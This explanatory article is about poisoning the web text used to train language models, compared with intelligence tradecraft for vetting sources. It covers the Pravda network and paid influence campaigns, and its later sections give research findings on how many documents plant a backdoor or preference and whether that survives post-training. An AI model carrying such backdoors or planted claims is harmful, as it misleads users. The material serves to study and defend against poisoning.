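# Poisoned Web Text in AI Training Data, and What Intelligence Tradecraft Offers for Vetting Sources

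## What is corpus poisoning, and what is open-source intelligence?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous quantities of text, most of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Corpus poisoning is placing text where an AI developer will collect it for training, in order to change how the model behaves. The text may contain a false claim that somebody wants the model to repeat, or it may teach the model to misbehave when a particular phrase appears.

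Intelligence services have worked with public text for much longer. Open-source intelligence, or OSINT, is intelligence produced from publicly available information such as newspapers, broadcasts, company registers and social media posts. (The term is unrelated to open-source software.) Opponents know that analysts read this material and sometimes write it to mislead them, so the profession has developed methods, called tradecraft, for judging who is behind a report and whether to believe it. AI developers now have a similar problem, but with far more text, most of which nobody reads.

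### From a web page to a chatbot's answer

In an invented example, Varnholm is a small northern port that freezes every January. A sailing enthusiast writes a blog post about northern harbours, and a stranger comments that Varnholm stays free of ice all winter. The stranger works for the port and wants more ships to call there. He or she didn't have to hack anything, because the blog accepts comments.

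A web page's path into training data begins with a crawl, a bulk copy of web pages made by an automated program. Common Crawl is the largest public one. It stores each page's code as the server sends it, before a browser runs the scripts that load further content, so the copy differs a little from what a visitor sees. This difference mattered when Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, traced how text from outsiders gets from web pages into training corpora. The wording of most online advertisements loads only when the scripts run, so the crawl misses it, but comments are usually in the page's original code and get copied. The team found comment sections on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned from a late-2025 crawl.

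Then comes curation, the steps that turn a crawl into a training corpus:

- **Text extraction** strips out menus and other page furniture and keeps what looks like the main text. Graf and colleagues put test passages in place of real comments in stored copies of pages (they posted nothing on live sites), and about 72% of them came through.
- **Filtering** applies rules and small automatic classifiers to throw out spam, text in unwanted languages and poor writing. Most pages with comments fall here. The filters score a page as a whole, so the Varnholm comment shares the fate of the blog post above it.
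- **Deduplication** deletes repeated copies of the same document.
- **Mixing** combines the surviving web pages with other material, such as computer code and encyclopedias, in proportions that the developer chooses.

Training corpora consist mostly of web text. In Dolma 3, the openly published corpus behind the Olmo family of models, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the available documents and Wikipedia supplies 0.067%, according to Graf and colleagues.

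Pretraining is the first and longest stage of learning. The model works through the corpus piece by piece, predicting what comes next, and after each batch the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. The blog post's only effect is to change a great many weights very slightly, and nobody can open the finished model and find the post in it.

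A pretrained model continues text but makes a poor assistant. Developers fix this in later stages, called post-training, by training the model on example conversations and rewarding it for good answers. The Varnholm comment is not used in post-training, but its influence may survive it. Graf and colleagues planted brand preferences in the pretraining text of small models and then gave the models a common kind of post-training. The post-training weakened the preferences, most of all in the larger models, but did not always remove them.

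Finally, a user asks the chatbot which northern ports are open in January. If enough text like the stranger's comment got into the training data, the answer may include Varnholm. By then, the blog's owner may have deleted the comment.

### Training and retrieval

The same sentence can reach the same user much more directly through retrieval. Many chatbots look up web pages while they answer, and the software gives the model the text of those pages along with the user's question. A chatbot that finds the blog today can repeat the claim about Varnholm even if its model never trained on the blog.

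The two answers might look identical, apart from a link to the blog in the second, but they need different repairs. If the claim came through retrieval, the chatbot's operator can block the blog, or the blog's owner can delete the comment, and the next answer will not contain the claim. If it came through training, deleting the page achieves nothing, because the model has already learned the claim. An operator who has noticed the problem can screen answers that mention Varnholm, but the association is still in the weights, and Graf and colleagues warn that removing poison at this stage may mean retraining the model from scratch.

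Asking again with web search switched off is a rough test of whether a false claim came from training or from a web search. If the error persists, the model either learned it in training or made it up. Strictly speaking, corpus poisoning covers only what a model learns in training.

### Planted claims and backdoors

The Varnholm comment is an example of a planted claim, which is poison that tries to make a model assert or favour something whatever the prompt. Its weakness for the planter is that people who could expose it will also see it. The port wants the model to tell everyone who asks about winter harbours that Varnholm is open, so rival ports, ship's captains who know better, and testers at the AI company will hear the claim too if they ask.

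A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. Suppose a prankster teaches a model to reply with a recipe for leek soup whenever a question contains the phrase "violet teaspoon". The model answers all other questions normally, including questions about soup. A backdoor could conceal harmful behaviour in the same way, and a tester who does not know the trigger could question the model for a year and find nothing wrong.

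Graf and colleagues sort poisoning by what the attacker wants. Some attackers want to influence the model's users by having it produce certain claims, narratives or recommendations. Others want to damage the model itself, for instance by making it comply with harmful requests, or answer with nonsense whenever certain phrases come up so that people learn nothing useful about those subjects. Planted claims often serve the first aim and backdoors the second, but a propagandist could also use a backdoor to make the model produce a claim only when the intended kind of user types certain words. In the nonsense attack, the trigger can be an ordinary phrase that people would type anyway, rather than a secret one.

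### Open-source intelligence and the path of a report

Organised open-source work in the United States began with monitoring enemy broadcasts. *Debating Open Source* (Favere, 2024), a CIA open-source officer's account of her field, dates it to February 1941, when the Roosevelt administration set up the Foreign Broadcast Monitoring Service, modelled on the BBC's own monitors, to follow Axis propaganda. The staff must have known that Berlin radio was not broadcasting for their benefit, but they still found it worth listening to.

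The definition has broadened since then. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the American intelligence agencies. Its open-source strategy for them for 2024 to 2026, *The INT of First Resort*, defines OSINT as intelligence that comes exclusively from publicly or commercially available information and meets a specific intelligence need. Commercially available information includes expensive satellite images and data feeds. Not everyone accepts such a broad definition. Janjeva, Harris and Byrne (2022) interviewed 34 people in and around the British security world for *The Future of Open Source Intelligence for UK National Security* and found no consensus on what counts as publicly available.

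The last part of ODNI's definition, the specific need, matters more for a comparison with AI training. A newspaper article becomes OSINT only when somebody uses it to answer a question. An AI developer crawls the web without a specific question to answer, and users bring their questions a year or two later.

The US Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* describes six steps in producing an intelligence report, and the Varnholm comment could pass through them too. In planning, a customer states a need. For example, a coastguard commander must know whether Varnholm will be open in January. In collection, officers gather relevant material, perhaps the port's website, a shipping newsletter and the sailing blog. This is "raw" intelligence, which nobody has yet examined thoroughly. Processing makes it usable, for example by translating the newsletter. In analysis, somebody evaluates all the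 material, adds context and writes a judgement, which produces "finished" intelligence. In dissemination, the report goes to the commander, who may well have further questions. Evaluation is the sixth step, but in practice it goes on throughout. The comment could be rejected at several of these steps, because at each of them a person could ask who wrote it.

### Why analysts expect planted material

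Much of the distortion in public sources is routine. The section on deception and bias in the US Army's manual *Open-Source Intelligence* (2012) begins with press offices, news organisations and the spokespeople of non-governmental organisations. Any of them may add, drop or alter information before it reaches the public, deliberately or not, and some publish one message in English for foreigners and another in the local language for people at home. The Army therefore wants readers to know a source's background and the purpose of what it publishes.

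Other material is aimed at a more specific audience. Goswami (2026), in *Counter-OSINT and Its Implications for India's Security Strategy*, uses the term "counter-OSINT" for the manipulation of open sources to deceive an opponent's intelligence effort. In his clearest example, Ukraine ran a disinformation effort called "Kherson First" in August and September 2022, during the campaigns around Kherson and Kharkiv. It played on what the Russian leadership already believed about Ukrainian objectives, and so kept the element of surprise. He also cites an older case, the stories that British agents placed in the American press during the Second World War. These fit the term less well because they were meant to sway the American public, though a foreign analyst who clipped American newspapers would have collected them too.

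That sort of spillover continues. *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (Bern, 2026) reports that Russian sources now use AI-generated videos to claim that Russia controls Ukrainian territory it has not seized. Analysts who track the front line through public footage have to deal with these videos, whoever the intended viewers are.

Planting material for analysts is easier when an adversary knows what they are looking for. Janjeva and colleagues, writing about intelligence collection, warn that adversaries may work out what kinds of data the British security community wants and "poison" the data before anyone collects it. In November 2026 it emerged that hackers had breached an unclassified open-source analysis system, affecting both the CIA and ODNI. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, reports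 that an adviser at the security firm Huntress thought the most valuable thing to learn from such a system was what analysts search for and which topics they track. Starks mentions no planted material, but a list of an analyst's searches would be a very good guide to where to plant it.

Despite these concerns, the intelligence profession has not rejected open sources. Favere looked for authors who dismiss them altogether and found only a couple, who complained mostly about deception.

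### Readers who did not choose their writers

The borrowing of vocabulary also goes the other way. Graf and colleagues modelled their attack on propaganda campaigns, with crawlers, and eventually language models, in place of the human audience. The comparison holds because an analyst reading the sailing blog and a curator (here, anyone who builds a training corpus) whose crawl includes it both rely on writers they did not choose. Both must decide what to believe, knowing that some of those writers may want to mislead them.

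The analyst, though, can read the blog, while the curator has far too much text to read. Dolma, an open corpus from 2024 and a forerunner of Dolma 3, holds three trillion tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. Reading 250 words a minute without stopping, one person would need about 17,000 years to read it. So the curator writes rules for sorting pages and applies them to all the pages at once, without ever considering the claim about Varnholm on its own. The analyst can stop at one odd sentence, ask who gains from it, and look up the harbour's ice records.

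Few analysts now read everything themselves. ODNI wants them to use generative AI to find common themes in data and summarise large amounts of text quickly, and it names inaccuracies and hallucinations among the risks. Another risk comes from the text used to train the models. If it included the claim about Varnholm, the analyst may see the claim again in a summary, this time without any mention of the blog, the comment section or the stranger's name.

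## Who plants text on the web for AI models to read?

Governments, advertising firms and angry website owners publish text that they hope, or seem to hope, will end up in an AI model. At least one firm has stated this aim in a contract. Publishing such text doesn't mean it reaches a model, and press reports tend to skip the steps in between.

Corpus poisoning works only if someone publishes a text, a crawler copies it, a model learns from it, and the model's answers change as a result. Anyone with a browser can check whether a text is online, and searching Common Crawl for it is only a little harder. Showing that a model learned from the text is much harder, because most developers keep their training data secret and outsiders can only probe the finished model. The model's answers are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a repeated claim may have come from retrieval rather than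 training.

None of this shows what the publisher intended, because propaganda written for human readers may end up in a training corpus even if the writer never thought about AI training.

### The Pravda network

The most closely studied case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. (It is separate from Pravda.ru.) Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024 and tied it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites copy all their material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Russian influencers, so one story can appear on dozens of sites and look like widespread agreement.

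The network publishes a huge number of articles for very few readers. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, counted an average of 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or about 3.6 million a year, and thought this was probably an underestimate. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks misinformation, reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that one of the network's English-language sites averaged 955 unique visitors a month, against 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The network's 67 Telegram channels averaged 43 followers each.

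In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project concluded from this mismatch that the network was probably writing for machines, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". The term means publishing material to make language models more likely to reproduce a certain narrative or worldview. It covers both training and retrieval, so it is broader than corpus poisoning, and much of the later confusion comes from this difference.

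The Pravda network's intent to influence AI models is still only a reasonable inference. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling a roundtable there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". This is good evidence of Dougan's own aims, but NewsGuard offers no evidence that he runs the Pravda sites, which carry some of his stories.

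The network may have other reasons for publishing so much. Viginum found that it works hard at search engine optimisation, which can attract people as well as machines. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets, and a count of 3.6 million articles could help with that. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), a group at the Atlantic Council think tank that investigates online influence campaigns, found that some of the links to the network on Wikipedia were in Bashkir and Tatar, minority languages of Russia. It took them as a sign that somebody was targeting Russia's own population.

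### What the audit of Common Crawl found

In April 2026 DFRLab published *Pravda in the pipeline*, the most direct attempt so far to trace propaganda into training data. The lab first searched Common Crawl for pages from known influence operations, then tested whether a model had memorised any of the text. The test used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has been through pretraining but not post-training, so it continues whatever text it is given. The lab gave the model the opening sentence of an article. If the model reproduced the rest nearly word for word, the article was almost certainly in its training data, because whole paragraphs are very unlikely to match by chance.

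| Material | In Common Crawl | In Llama 3.1 405B Base |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda's English-language site | 37 articles in November 2024, roughly 40,000 a year later | Not testable, as most of the text is newer than the model's data |
| An RT article of January 2023 on supposed US-Ukrainian "biolabs" | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Completed almost word for word |
| "Reliable Russian News", a site of Russia's long-running Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | No text recovered |
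| Sites of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms that spread state media under other names | Pages archived, but no article text in those checked | No text recovered |
| Press releases on Glassbridge domains | Archived with their text | One completed almost word for word, plus some firms' phone numbers and addresses |

The Pravda figures rose a thousandfold in a year. The site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, as ordinary sites do to attract search traffic, and DFRLab thinks Common Crawl's program had probably also started to rate the site more highly. Still, each monthly Common Crawl release contains about two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 Pravda pages were in a single release, they would make up one page in 50,000.

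DFRLab calls the number "paltry" but expects that the pages will "almost certainly" skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The audit did not test this forecast, but it has some merit, because the pages' share of the whole crawl may be the wrong measure. Pravda could supply most of the pages on an obscure subject, such as an alleged weapons laboratory in Armenia. DFRLab also cites an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to compromise a model, but those documents taught a backdoor, which is different from getting a model to treat a claim as true.

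For Pravda, the audit shows only that the text was published and that a crawl copied it. For the RT article, it also shows that the model had learned the text. This is the audit's strongest result. But RT writes for people, millions of whom visit its site, and the article appeared only weeks after ChatGPT's release. Nothing suggests that its author was thinking about training data. The article looks like ordinary propaganda that a crawler happened to pick up, which is a problem for a developer but does not meet the definition of corpus poisoning.

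A model that can continue an RT article may still answer correctly when someone asks whether the laboratories exist. DFRLab reports no test of that kind, so whether the article changed any answers is unknown.

A blank in the table does not prove that a model never trained on the text. DFRLab takes the Doppelgänger result to show that a page in Common Crawl will not necessarily reach a model. That is true, and Meta does filter and deduplicate its data before training. But the test cannot show that the Doppelgänger pages were kept out, because models mostly reproduce text that appears many times in their training data. Ten thousand different pages, each appearing once, could influence a model slightly without leaving a sentence that anyone could extract.

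The Glassbridge result has a firmer explanation, which is that those sites load their articles with scripts. Common Crawl doesn't run scripts, so its copies contained no article text. The choice of web template seems to have done more to keep Chinese propaganda out of training data than any deliberate defence. Press releases on the same domains did not depend on scripts. The one that Llama completed came from China's state broadcaster, CGTN, and advertised a documentary on the Iraq War. DFRLab credits its picture of the release to PR Newswire, a commercial distribution service, so Llama may have learned the text from another site.

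DFRLab notes that Llama's training data ends in December 2023, which made the model about two generations old at the time of the audit. The investigators chose it because few base models of that size are publicly available. They also caution that no method of this kind can reconstruct exactly what a model trained on.

Given these caveats, the audit supports only one reading of its headline claim that LLM training data "has already been compromised". The RT result is evidence that at least one large model learned from state propaganda. But the audit provides no evidence either way on whether the Pravda network has got into a model and changed its answers, because the investigators had no suitable model to test. Most readers will probably take the claim to be about Pravda, since the article opens with the network and names it in the title.

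### Why two audits of chatbots disagree

For its March 2025 audit, NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by the Pravda network and put each to 10 chatbots in three different ways, which gave 450 answers. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of the answers, refuted it in 48.22% and gave no judgement in 18.22%. The first figure is the one people quote most often. In 56 answers, the chatbots linked directly to Pravda articles carrying false claims.

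NewsGuard's audit did not show that a Russian disinformation network had flooded AI training data, although Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet, covered it under the title *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). In NewsGuard's summary, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) refer to "retrieved data", though the full report also discusses the saturation of training data. At least one of the chatbot answers in the audit must have come from retrieval. A chatbot told the analysts that fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, and cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its audit on 6 March, far too soon for anyone to have trained a model on that article and released it.

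DFRLab's count points the same way. With only 37 English-language Pravda articles in the whole of Common Crawl in November 2024, the chatbots of early 2025 can have learned very little from that source. (AI companies also run crawlers of their own, and nobody outside knows what those collected.)

On 22 April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda, another possible sign of its influence, appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those answers used the link to support a false claim.

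Much of the gap between 33% and 5% comes from how the two teams asked their questions. NewsGuard asked about each story once as an "innocent" user seeking the facts, once with a leading question that assumed the story was true, and once as a "malign" actor trying to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for bypassing its safeguards. So two-thirds of its questions pushed the chatbot towards the false story. Alyukov and colleagues asked neutral questions that required a yes or no answer.

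The supposed Ukrainian ban on Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, illustrates the difference. The app was never available in Ukraine. NewsGuard asked why Zelensky had banned it, and six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and none of the 32 answers linked to Pravda. NewsGuard did not publish separate results for its three styles of question, so outsiders cannot tell how often a neutral question got a false answer. However, the question about the effigy was neutral, and four chatbots repeated the story as fact.

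The two studies also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if the chatbot repeated the claim "only with a caveat urging caution". Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Ten of their answers with Pravda links described "conflicting reports" and ten called the claim unverified, and a NewsGuard analyst might have counted some of these as misinformation. The studies also tested different sets of chatbots, and some companies may have blocked the Pravda sites in the weeks between the two tests, after NewsGuard had publicised them.

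Both percentages were measured on questions chosen because Kremlin propagandists had an answer to them, so an ordinary user's chance of encountering Russian propaganda must be far lower.

### Gaps in coverage, or manipulation?

Alyukov and colleagues found that all 34 links to Pravda came from five of their 13 questions, each about an obscure claim. Copilot linked to Pravda all eight times it was asked whether American laboratories were developing biological weapons in Armenia. Three other questions concerned famous claims that the mainstream press has debunked many times, such as the claim that NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and these never produced a link to Pravda.

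The researchers attribute this to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for such a subject finds whatever is available. The researchers argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. They conclude, in their subtitle, that the links "reflect information gaps, not manipulation".

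That goes further than their evidence. A void cannot produce a link to Pravda unless somebody publishes an article that fills it. The researchers accept that a campaign could target voids deliberately, but think it unlikely here because the Pravda sites translate everything in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered it. A network that publishes on everything will still fill the voids, without having to find them. McKenzie Sadeghi, a co-author of NewsGuard's audit, used the idea this way in *AI and Data Voids* (2025), subtitled "How Propaganda Exploits Gaps in Online Information". The two sides agree on the mechanism more than their titles suggest, and differ mainly on whom to blame.

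Counting links is also a poor test of the kind of grooming that would matter most, because a link is a sign of retrieval, not of training. Gemini never linked to Pravda in this study, yet it supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, giving about 14 of the 21 false answers. Those answers could have come from training data, other websites or the model making things up. The study wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations, and the paper says that fabrication by the model cannot be fully ruled out.

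Both audits measured what chatbots say when they can search the web. They show that Pravda's text sometimes gets into answers, but neither team could test whether it has got into any model's weights.

### Firms that sell influence over chatbots

Proof of intent is rare, but American legal filings sometimes provide it. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires firms that do political work in the United States for foreign clients to file their contracts with the Justice Department, which publishes them. Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, filed one for work on behalf of Israel. Responsible Statecraft, the online magazine of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, reported that the original contract was worth $6 million and called for "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Parscale confirmed in the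 Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* that he was using the sites to influence chatbots, and pointed out that his filings disclosed this.

His team built nine websites and then made a mock AI platform to test whether it would pick up their content, according to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026). The Quincy Institute (2026) found that most of the sites get a few hundred visitors a month, and put the total value of the contract by then at $46.5 million. That total covers more than influencing chatbots, since at least 80% of the content in the original contract was for young people on TikTok, YouTube and similar platforms. In a June 2026 update, Clock Tower X (2026) listed $4.5 million a month for "digital advertising" and did not mention AI.

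There is less evidence that planted text influences AI models than that people plant it for this purpose. In July 2026 the news site Drop Site investigated how chatbots handled Parscale's websites. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Drop Site concluded many chatbots, particularly Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini, "had been successfully trained on data from those websites", while others often cited the sites without a warning. The citations are good evidence that chatbots retrieved the sites. Evidence of training would be a much bigger discovery, but the magazine does not explain how Drop Site could tell, and a chatbot's answers about its own training data are not reliable.

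The article was mainly about a newer Israeli project, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which looks like an American think tank. According to a small notice at the foot of its pages, an advertising firm called Piro runs it for the Israeli Government Advertising Agency. Piro has received $900,000. The site published more than 100 reports in its first days in August 2026, none with a named author. Responsible Statecraft ran 12 of them through an AI detector, which flagged all 12 as machine-written, 11 with high confidence.

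There is a strong case that the institute is meant for machines, but this intent is inferred because Piro does not state it in its agreement, whereas Parscale's is on file. The stated goal, which Gizmodo quotes from the filings, is to "educate the U.S. public". Gault (2026), in *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, found that every headline is a question like those people type into a chatbot, and that the site has a special file to help language models read it. Neither feature would prove much alone, since plenty of ordinary websites have question headlines and the special file is no secret. But Piro also sells a service called "AI Story Optimization", which it advertises to companies that want chatbots to give favorable answers about their brands.

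One Hanover Institute report, *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026), is about chatbots themselves. It says that tests of leading chatbots find measurable bias against racial, ethnic and religious groups. Piro had to file the report with the Justice Department, like any other foreign agent's publication.

The Hanover material has already reached users. *Incident 1659* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, records tests in which ChatGPT and Perplexity cited the institute when asked neutral questions. The site was so new that the chatbots almost certainly found it through web search rather than learning about it in training. A later crawl may collect the same pages for training, but nobody has yet shown that this has happened.

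A fact-checker would also have trouble with much of this material. The institute cites real sources, writes in a neutral tone and sometimes contradicts the Israeli government. In one report, it argues that there is only weak evidence that foreign funding of universities explains antisemitic incidents, a theory Benjamin Netanyahu has promoted. The slant lies largely in which questions the institute asks and whose figures it prefers, so a curator who checked the reports sentence by sentence might find little to delete.

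### A think tank for human readers

In the same month, OpenAI banned a group of apparently Russian ChatGPT accounts that had been promoting another invented institute, the Burke Institute. Fortune (2026) reported that made-up people praised the institute on Facebook, LinkedIn, X, Substack and Telegram. OpenAI found that individual accounts' posts got few views, although some Telegram channels had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers.

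The Burke case resembles Hanover mostly in appearance. The propagandists used a language model to help promote the institute, but the known evidence shows only that they published the results, not that they wanted other models to read them.

The Burke case is useful mainly as a check on the reasoning about Pravda. Investigators treated Pravda's tiny human audience as a sign that its text was meant for AI models. Most of the Burke posts also had a tiny audience, and the simplest explanation is that the campaign was not very good. Low readership is stronger evidence when the output is as vast as Pravda's, but it is still weak without something else, such as a contract or a statement from the people in charge.

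### Volunteers who want to spoil the data

Some people try to poison training data to make models worse in general, rather than to make them repeat a particular claim. In January 2026 The Register, a technology news site, reported on a campaign that asked website owners to serve AI crawlers subtly faulty material, including computer code with mistakes. Its organisers, some of whom reportedly worked for large American AI companies, said openly that they wanted to damage AI systems. Other site owners run software that leads crawlers into an endless maze of gibberish, often because they are fed up with the load crawlers put on their servers.

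The campaign is clearly meant to affect AI training directly, whereas no one can say for certain that Pravda is. But there is no public evidence that the campaign's faulty material has survived curation at any AI company, let alone made a model worse.

Many news publishers take the milder step of blocking AI crawlers, which may also distort training data, though unintentionally. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) found that uneven blocking by news sites may tilt training data towards low-quality or polarised content. A newspaper that blocks crawlers protects its own articles but slightly increases Pravda's share of the remaining news.

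## How much planted text does it take to change a model?

Researchers can measure the effect of planted text by training one model on ordinary text and another on the same text plus a known amount of poisoned text, then comparing the two. They use their own models because outsiders cannot remove the Pravda articles from a commercial model's training data and retrain it. The researchers' models are much smaller than commercial ones, because pretraining is expensive and a good experiment needs many runs.

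The amount of planted text needed depends heavily on what the attacker wants. A few hundred documents can install a crude backdoor in a pretrained model, but the same number failed completely to install one more useful to an attacker. Post-training then removes some planted behaviour almost entirely but has little effect on the rest.

### A thousandth of the corpus

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to test whether poison from pretraining survives post-training. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters (weights) on 100 billion tokens from the Dolma dataset. Poison made up 0.1% of the training text. They then put every model through ordinary post-training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

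The team tried four kinds of poison in separate models. Three were backdoors. When the trigger appeared, the model would produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions, or comply with a harmful request, depending on the backdoor. The fourth kind was planted claims, some about products (HP printers are better than Epson's) and some plainly false (Mont Blanc is taller than Everest).

Three of the four attacks survived post-training. The gibberish backdoor still worked on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, while answers to other prompts were as fluent as a clean model's. The planted product claims and false facts also persisted. Safety training overwrote the backdoor for harmful requests, although the trigger still tended to make the answers incoherent.

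Zhang and colleagues then lowered the dose of the gibberish poison and found that it still clearly worked at 0.001%.

A small percentage of a large corpus is still a lot of text. To poison 0.1% of a trillion-token corpus, an attacker must supply a billion tokens, roughly the length of 7,500 novels. If attackers needed a fixed share, developers could protect their models simply by training on more text.

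### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more text, at about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. The team also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and the team trained three models for every combination.

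The backdoor was again the one that makes a model produce gibberish. The team measured this by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The backdoor was no weaker in the largest model, even though the poisoned share of its training text was more than 20 times smaller.

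The smallest of the three doses tried that worked was 250 documents, so the threshold for this backdoor lies somewhere between 100 and 250. The older results fit this quite well. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so their lowest clearly effective dose was a million tokens, and the next dose down was 100,000. Souly and colleagues failed with about 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and succeeded with 420,000 (250 documents). The two teams wrote their poison differently, so the agreement is only rough.

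### Why a count is worse news than a rate

Suppose the developer whose crawler found the Varnholm comment trains its next model on ten times as much web text. If the attack's success depends on the share of text that is poisoned, the stranger from the port has to post ten times as many comments. If it depends on the number of poisoned comments, the original number is still enough, and there are ten times as many pages to post them on. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models and training datasets grow.

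Adding clean text is no defence, because it lowers the poison rate without reducing the number of planted pages. Filtering does reduce that number, but an attacker can offset a filter that removes 90% of the poison by planting ten times as much. How hard that is depends on the chance that a planted page reaches the corpus.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may be why the extra clean text doesn't drown out the poison. Another plausible reason is that a rare trigger appears nowhere in the clean text, so nothing there contradicts the poison. That second reason would not apply to the port at Varnholm, since other pages may well mention the ice.

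The team also tested an attack that did not produce gibberish. They took a half-pretrained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained it to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. The same was true when the team added the poison during post-training. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for a success rate above 80%, whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

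### What further training removes

Souly and colleagues also checked how long the German backdoor lasted. Once it worked almost every time, they continued pretraining on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more batches. The backdoor slowly weakened, at different speeds depending on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches, but three mixtures were too few to establish a pattern.

A small amount of targeted training worked far better. The team trained the model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. This was a stand-in for safety training, which also teaches a model to do the opposite of an undesirable behaviour. But the researchers knew which behaviour to train against. A developer unaware of the backdoor could do this only by luck, or because safety training already covers the hidden behaviour.

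The well-known figure of 250 documents comes from the gibberish backdoor, which this study never put through post-training, so it applies only to pretrained models and doesn't establish what a finished chatbot would do. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that a gibberish backdoor would survive post-training, at least with a million tokens of poison and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

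### Planted preferences

In training experiments, Graf and colleagues planted preferences that should appear without any trigger, which would be more useful to a propagandist than gibberish. They used three pairs of rivals (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna) and five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They scored each model by whether it assigned a higher probability to a sentence praising the planted brand or to the same sentence with the names swapped.

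A clean model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the planted brand 52.5% of the time, close to chance. Poison rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% raised this by 11.2, 18.7 and 19.0 percentage points. The lowest rate therefore produced more than half the increase of a rate a hundred times higher.

Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses example conversations, then removed most of the effect, shrinking the three shifts to 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points. These shifts are small for a test with 20 held-out questions per brand pair, and the largest dose did not produce the largest shift. One of the three layouts used for the planted text had no remaining effect at this model size. The score only compares the probabilities of two sentences, so a three-point shift does not mean that the model would tell three more users in every hundred that Boeing is better.

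Graf and colleagues report poison rates, but their figures also allow a rough comparison by amount. They trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, which gives these totals:

| Model | Poison rate | Poison tokens (approx.) | Shift before instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 points |
| 709M | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 points |
| 65M | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 points |
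| 709M | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 points |

Similar amounts of poison had similar effects, even though the rate differed tenfold. So the amount may matter more than the rate for planted preferences as well, at least before post-training. But the evidence is thin, because the models were tiny and the poison for each brand pair consisted of 40 short texts that the team must have repeated thousands of times to reach the higher doses.

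Brand preferences are also an easy target, because the rest of the corpus does not settle whether Boeing is better than Airbus. Medicine is a harder test. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a popular open training dataset, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered data were more likely to spread medical errors.

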